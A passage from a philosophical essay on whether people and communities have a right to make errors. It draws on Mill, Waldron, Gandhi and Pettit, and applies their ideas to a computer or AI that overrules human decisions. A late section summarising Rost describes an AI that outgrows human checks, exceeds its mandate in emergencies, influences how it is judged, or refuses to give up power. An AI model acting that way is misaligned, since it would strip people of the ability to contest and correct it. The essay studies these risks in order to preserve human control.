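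If the software were better than the engineers from the start, these precautions would leave people outside the trial area drinking worse water for longer than necessary, and some might become ill. The test should therefore apply to the existing system too. If the engineers had never checked residents' taps for lead, keeping them in charge might already be a large and lasting error that nobody had noticed.

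## Whether the freedom to err is valuable in itself

The test for allowing an error is based only on the harm it would do and what people would learn from it. By that test, a city should never let its residents choose badly if they could learn the same thing from a simulation. Some people think the residents would still lose something if they weren't free to choose badly.

Imagine two towns where people have lived equally well for 50 years. In both towns, the residents debate and vote on everything important, and they have always chosen the best option available. They know the same facts, and their histories are identical. The only difference is that one town has a computer that checks every vote and would replace any bad choice with the best one, but it has never had to. The residents know about the computer and vote as carefully as if it weren't there.

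Only the open town, which has no computer, could have chosen badly. Neither it nor the guarded town has made an error, so neither has learned from one. Anyone who thinks the guarded town lacks something must therefore value the ability to err even when nobody errs. In a third town, the managed town, the computer makes every decision and the residents spend their time fishing.

| | Open town | Guarded town | Managed town |
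|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | residents | residents | computer |
| Could a bad choice take effect? | yes | no | no |
| Do residents practise judging? | yes | yes | no |
| Results | best available | best available | best available |

The guarded town may lack something even if the computer has never changed a resident's day, because things that never happen can matter to people. The philosopher Philip Pettit points out that a real friend is one who would stick by you in bad times as well as good. If you learned that a friend would have deserted you had you fallen ill, you would have reason to mind, even if you had always been healthy.

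Reactions to the guarded town are hard to interpret, though, because it is hard to imagine a computer that is certain never to go wrong. Someone who dislikes the town may be worried that the computer will break down, which is a worry about results.

### What choosing does for the chooser

Mill's argument about character explains what is wrong with the managed town. In *On Liberty*, he says that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference "only in making a choice", and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. A man who lets others plan his life needs only the ability to imitate. Mill concedes that such a man might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asks what he would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. Exchanging people for these machines would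 be a considerable loss, he thinks, even though he considers the people of his day poor specimens of what humans could become.

This argument makes a causal claim, that choosing develops people's abilities, and a claim about value, that a person who has developed them is better in himself, not just more useful to others. Mill complained that most people hardly saw any intrinsic worth in spontaneity. If Mill was right that it has such worth, the managed town lacks something important even if it is run well.

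Residents of the guarded town weigh evidence, argue and decide, so they exercise their judgment as much as residents of the open town do. Mill's argument is a reason to let people choose, but not to let their bad choices take effect. A chess student can get plenty of practice against an opponent who lets her take back her blunders. Real voters might become lazy if they knew that a computer would catch their mistakes, but that would be only a practical reason to leave them some consequences.

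Mill also thought the value of choosing for oneself was a matter of degree. Nobody believes people should live as if no one before them had learned anything, and he said a person's abilities get exercise in proportion to how much of his conduct he decides for himself. Most residents of a city have never had a say in how engineers treat the water, so they would lose little practice in choosing if software took over the job. They would lose far more if it chose their work, friends and religion.

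Mill's argument does not entitle people to learn by making mistakes that harm others. He thought that rules of justice develop people's concern for others, and that this fully makes up for what the rules prevent them from doing. He objected to restraints that protect nobody and exist only because other people disapprove.

### A right to choose wrongly

In his 1981 article "A Right to Do Wrong", the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended a claim that does apply to the guarded town. In one of his examples, a man wins a lottery and spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, giving nothing to a charity in desperate need. Waldron thinks the man acts wrongly but that nobody may stop him.

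Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of lecture notes on the article, resolves this apparent contradiction by distinguishing liberties from claims. A person has a liberty to do something if he has no duty not to do it. He has a claim if other people have a duty to him, such as a duty not to interfere. If the lottery winner ought to give some of the money away, he has no liberty to keep it all, but he still has a claim that others leave him alone.

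A Pomona College outline of the article separates Waldron's weaker claim, that there can be a right to do wrong, from his stronger claim that there must be one. The stronger claim depends on the generality of rights, which protect broad kinds of choice, such as how to spend money or whom to vote for. If the protection ended wherever one option was morally wrong, it would cover little more than trivial choices, such as between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The guarded town's computer has never interfered with anyone, but it would, so the residents lack the protection Waldron describes.

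In *Defending the right to do wrong*, Herstein (2012) argues that people need some protected freedom to do wrong if they are to live autonomously and form their own moral character. Bolinger (2017) disagrees in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, because people can still make moral choices among permissible acts, some of which are better than others. For example, if the law made a lottery winner give a tenth of his money to charity, he could still be generous or mean with the rest. He could also shape his life through choices with no moral significance, such as whether to take up the piano or the violin.

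Bolinger thinks the belief in a right to do wrong comes from caution, because wrongly interfering is riskier than wrongly holding back. The right would then depend on the fallibility of whoever might interfere, so it would not protect people from a computer that never mistook a right act for a wrong one. Kobayashi's defence of freedom similarly fails in an all-knowing society.

The Pomona notes suggest another reason to value the right, which is that choosing well is worth less if choosing badly was impossible. A 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt casts doubt on this. In it, someone is ready to force a man to make a certain decision if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise, but the man makes it on his own and nobody interferes. Frankfurt argued that the man is fully responsible for his decision. Philosophers still dispute this, but if Frankfurt was right, the guarded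 town's residents deserve as much credit for their good votes as the open town's.

Even Waldron's supporters need to limit the right to do wrong. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (Wellman, 2021) notes William Galston's reply to Waldron that the right could cover only wrongs that do not violate other people's rights. Wellman would restrict it to acts that are permissible but reflect badly on the person who does them. This may protect a stingy lottery winner but not a stingy benefits office, because claimants have a right to their benefits. The argument therefore gives people some protection from government but gives governments very little freedom to err.

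A movement for disabled people's rights defends a similar area of personal choice. In the 1960s, Bengt Nirje set up a group in Sweden in which people with and without intellectual disabilities planned an outing, went on it, and discussed it afterwards. The disabled members made their own decisions, and the others had instructions not to interfere, even if the disabled members made mistakes. Robert Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, saw similar reforms in Sweden and Denmark.

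Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, argued that disabled Americans should have a "fair and prudent share" of everyday risk. According to the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, he observed that services had existed to protect, comfort and watch them, and warned that this could smother them emotionally. He thought that overprotection held back people's development and damaged their sense of dignity, and that removing all risk from their lives made other people think less of them.

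Mill would recognise the point about development, but the point about how other people see us depends on a comparison. If every other adult in a town may cross the road alone and one woman may not, her neighbours will probably come to see her as a child. The guarded town's computer protects everyone equally, so no resident looks inferior to another, just as few drivers feel insulted by a seat belt. The argument is much stronger against a government that manages only some of its citizens, for example by giving welfare recipients a payment card that won't buy alcohol.

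Perske wanted people to face reasonable risks that suited their abilities. Without that condition, an understaffed care home could excuse a resident's fall by saying it had respected her dignity.

### Responsibility for other people

So far, the chooser has borne most of the risk. The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argues for letting people put others at risk, in order to explain why a good God would allow humans to harm one another. He thinks being responsible for other people is a great good, and that nobody has much responsibility for people he can't seriously harm. Suppose a father asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but watches every move and steps in at the first mistake. The elder son could fairly complain that he isn't really in charge.

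This argument is right that something is missing from the guarded town. Its voters are like a learner driver whose instructor has a second brake. The learner gets all the practice Mill could want, but the safety of pedestrians does not depend entirely on her. However, it would be outrageous to remove the instructor's brake just to give her more responsibility, because that would endanger the pedestrians.

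Swinburne tries to justify the victims' suffering. He argues that God gave people life and everything good in it, and so has rights over them that no human has over a stranger. He also thinks it is good for a person to be of use to others, even by suffering in a way that gives them a serious choice. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), he applies this to the enslavement of Africans, arguing that it gave slavers the choice of whether to enslave and ordinary people the choice of whether to campaign against it. Many readers find this appalling, and a slave could object that she would rather have been useful in some other way. Governments cannot use the argument, because they did not give their citizens life and cannot make amends to the dead.

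Yet people do accept that others may be somewhat worse off for the sake of responsibility. Suppose a wise agency could place every newborn with the couple who would raise it best. Most parents would refuse to take part, even if they believed their child would do slightly better elsewhere. Parents may choose a mediocre school or move away from a child's friends, and the state steps in only when their care falls below a minimum standard.

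The parents' case suggests a distinction between giving people less than the best and giving them less than they have a right to. Many errors still leave everyone with at least what they have a right to, and the freedom to make such errors is much easier to defend than the freedom to wrong people.

### Who pays for the lesson

When a government allows errors in order to learn from them, everyone else learns from some people's losses. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to treat people merely as a means, and doctors who run trials have had to take this seriously. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964, says that the search for knowledge must never take precedence over the rights and interests of trial participants. Participants must normally consent, may leave at any time, and must receive treatment and compensation if the research harms them.

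Public policy rarely meets this standard. American federal rules exempt many of the government's studies of benefit programmes from the usual requirements for consent and ethical review. The people Robodebt pursued had not agreed to test anything and could not withdraw.

A city can't get consent from everyone who uses its buses, since one objector could then block any new timetable. But it can warn people about a trial, let them return to the old programme where this is practical, and stop once the evidence is clear. It can also pay compensation, although it may be unable to identify who was harmed. In the 500-person pilot of a training programme that helps only 40% of people, 300 people fail to benefit. About 250 would have failed under the old programme as well, and nobody can tell which 50 of the 300 would have succeeded. The city could therefore pay all 500. If each lost success costs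 a person $6,000 on average, the total is $300,000, or $600 each. This is very little compared with the value of the nearly 100,000 extra successes that the same pilot would have led to if the programme had helped 60%.

Rules like these can make it fairer to learn from errors, because the city can tell participants what their sacrifice was for. An error is much harder to justify to its victims if its only benefit is that the city was free to make it. A man who lost his home through a foolish decision might accept the loss more easily if he had helped make the decision, but the city could not offer that reason to a child, a foreigner or anyone else who had no vote.

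### A people's right to govern itself badly

Gandhi argued that a whole people should be free to err. In his best-known statement of this view, published in his newspaper *Young India*, he wrote that freedom is not worth having unless it includes "freedom to err and even to sin". He said that God had given this freedom to the humblest creatures, and that he could not understand how experienced and able people could enjoy taking it from others. *The Gospel Of Freedom*, an anthology of his writings, dates the statement to 12 March 1931, a week after he agreed a truce with the British viceroy of India. That October he added that every nation is fit to manage its own affairs, "no matter how badly", just as it is fit to eat and breathe.

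Gandhi sometimes defended mistakes for what they teach. In December 1947, four months after independence, he described making mistakes and correcting them as the proper way to progress. But his 1931 statements do not depend on mistakes teaching anything. Under the position he took then, a nation would be entitled to manage its own affairs even if it never learned from its mistakes.

Mill limited his defence of liberty to peoples who could already improve themselves through free and equal discussion. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty* he accepts despotism over peoples he calls barbarians, provided that the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

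A supporter of rule by AI could use Mill's exception by arguing that humans are now to AI what he thought Indians were to the British. But the exception is weak because it lets the ruler decide when the subjects are ready. British officials kept finding that Indians were not ready, and under their rule a famine in Bengal killed perhaps three million people in 1943 and the years after.

Gandhi opposed a bad foreign government, but he also addressed what to think of an excellent one. He wrote in 1930 that golden shackles are far worse than iron ones, because people easily forget that they are wearing them. On that view, the comforts of the faultless city would be a reason to distrust it. His worry is partly practical, since people who forget that they are not free may not notice when someone restricts them further.

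The people who suffer most from a nation's errors often have the least say in them. B. R. Ambedkar, who represented the people whom caste Hindus treated as untouchable, told Gandhi in 1931 that he had no homeland. Ambedkar wanted India to govern itself, but with guaranteed political power for the untouchables, because independence might otherwise leave them at the mercy of the upper castes.

Gandhi put limits on freedom too. In September 1931 he demanded a constitution that would give India "the right to sin", if need be, but in the same passage he said it would have no room for untouchability or alcohol. The freedom he claimed for the nation therefore did not extend to individuals who wanted to drink. The Satyagraha Foundation's *Gandhi’s Concept of Freedom* quotes a remark that fits Ambedkar's concern better, in which Gandhi says that real freedom will come when everyone can resist the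 abuse of authority, not when a few people acquire authority.

The political theorist Michael Walzer applied a claim like Gandhi's to democracies, writing that the people have a right to act wrongly, much as they have a right to act stupidly. In *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Øverland and Barry (2011) formulate this as the thesis that if a democratic society adopts certain wrongful policies by democratic procedures, others have a duty not to prevent it. Supporters can exclude extreme cases, such as enslaving a minority, but Øverland and Barry reject the thesis entirely.

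Wellman reaches a similar conclusion in reply to the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who defends a legitimate state's right to do wrong. He argues that an individual's right to do wrong never covers violating other people's rights, so states cannot appeal to it to defend injustice. He also does not think collective self-determination is valuable enough to justify a state's right to do wrong. If it were, the right would cover only wrongs against the state's own citizens, not wrongs against foreigners.

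These objections barely weaken Walzer's claim that people have a right to act stupidly. A town that votes for a charming tram over a faster bus may be making a mistake, but it isn't violating anyone's rights.

It is unclear who benefits from this right. In a town of 100,000 voters, each voter has little control over the result. If control were all that mattered, each would lose almost nothing if a computer replaced the voters. Stilz emphasises the wish to govern together with particular people. According to Wellman, she would defend Denmark's right to stay independent of Sweden even if the two countries had indistinguishable laws and values. The Danes would lose something in a merger even if every policy stayed the same.

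The freedom to err can be compared to singing in a choir. One singer among a hundred makes little difference to the sound, but she would not accept a perfect recording as a substitute for singing. People can create this kind of value only by acting together, but it still matters to each of them. As Ambedkar saw, it is worth less to people whom the others exclude.

### The kindly master

Pettit's theory of freedom gives the clearest account of what the guarded town lacks. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit also cites Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but law and custom would let him stop her whenever he chose.

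The guarded town's computer is a kindly master, because the residents could do nothing if it started to overrule good votes. Under Pettit's theory, they could keep the computer without being dominated if they could vote to switch it off. It would then be acting on their authority even when it blocked a bad choice, more like a friend who looks after someone's car keys during a party.

They could then make an error by switching it off at the wrong time. If the town tried to prevent this by allowing the residents to overrule the computer only when they were right, somebody would have to judge whether they were right, and that judge would have the final say. If the judge was the computer, the residents would have no power over it. A real power to overrule therefore includes the power to overrule wrongly, although this does not make the wrong decisions valuable.

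The philosopher Matthew Kramer doubts that unused power takes away anyone's freedom. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a nearby community, but who hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer argues that the giant's neighbours are no less free if there is practically no chance that he will interfere. On this view, the guarded town's residents lose no freedom as long as the computer is certain to remain good. Nobody could be that certain about a real computer, so Kramer and Pettit could agree that people should keep control of it.

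People may find it difficult to keep control if the computer is far more capable than they are. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers an AI that greatly outperforms every human institution but has authority only over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. The constitution lets humans suspend or dissolve the AI's role and requires them to renew it regularly. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

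Even so, Rost concludes that the AI would dominate people, because they could not effectively contest its decisions. Legislators can control a central bank because they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its officials, appoint new ones and change its mandate. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost expects the checks on a vastly superior AI to fail together, since they all depend on people being able to judge its work. A legal power to switch it off is not enough. If the council voted to switch off the software that runs the trains and nobody could run them without it, the council would soon have to switch it back on.

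Rost also describes how people could give up control without deciding to. Legislatures might see the AI do one job well and sensibly give it another, and then another. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. The Romans partly guarded against this by giving a dictator full authority in a crisis for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus is supposed to have resigned after 16 days. Rost notes that an AI that refused to give up power might not face the political consequences that a Roman dictator would have faced.

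Superior ability does not by itself determine who should decide. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they should be the boss. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's permission.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to a wise AI. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand the authority's reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. Drivers already treat navigation software this way. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority but thinks it weakens as the AI becomes more capable, because the AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. It could also change the world so much that nobody could tell how things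 would have gone without it.

Rost takes these standards from democratic theory, so rule by AI might seem bound to fail them. Rost replies that not everything fails them, since existing institutions have a mixed record. That is true, but it does not show that a government must meet them. Someone who cares only about results could accept that an AI dominates people and ask why that matters. Rost answers that people would still need an independent way to check that the results were good. This is a strong point about real governments, but it does not apply to the guarded town, where everyone knows that the results are good. Only the belief that self-government is valuable for its own sake could explain an objection to the computer there.

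Acting on that belief does more harm as the computer improves. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 decisions a year for a city and gets 10 wrong. Residents overrule 20 decisions, correcting five errors but replacing 15 good decisions with bad ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 20. If the computer improves until it makes only one error a year and residents still overrule 20 decisions, they will make 19 new errors even if they catch that one. Overruling would then add 18 errors a year instead of 10.

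The residents might reasonably accept worse outcomes in exchange for a say in library hours and the design of a park, but not for a say in drug doses. They could also keep the power to overrule decisions and use it less often. Patients rarely overrule their surgeons, but they would be foolish to sign away the right to refuse an operation. The argument that beginners should not overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves is therefore a good reason to defer to him during most of his games, but not to let him choose which games they play.

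### Wanting the power but not the errors

These arguments make a good case for two kinds of freedom. People should be free to choose badly in some area of life at their own risk, and a political community should keep an effective power to overrule its decision-makers. Both freedoms are valuable even if nobody ever misuses them, although people who think only welfare matters will not agree that they are valuable for their own sake. Neither freedom entitles people to violate the rights of others.

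The case for wanting actual errors is much weaker. If the open town's residents noticed that they had gone 50 years without an error, it would be absurd for them to build an ugly bridge on purpose. They would already have had all the practice in choosing that Mill wanted, and people can have a right to do wrong without exercising it. Swinburne's elder son is just as responsible for his brother if he looks after him well. Even people who treasure the memory of a disastrous holiday seldom try to have another.

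The residents might still have one reason to choose badly, which is to test whether a bad vote would take effect. After 50 years of perfect votes, they have no direct evidence that it would, and someone might have installed a computer in their basement too. They could vote for a slightly slower tram route and see whether the tram took it. That would be a good reason to make a small error, but the error would be valuable only for what they learned from it.
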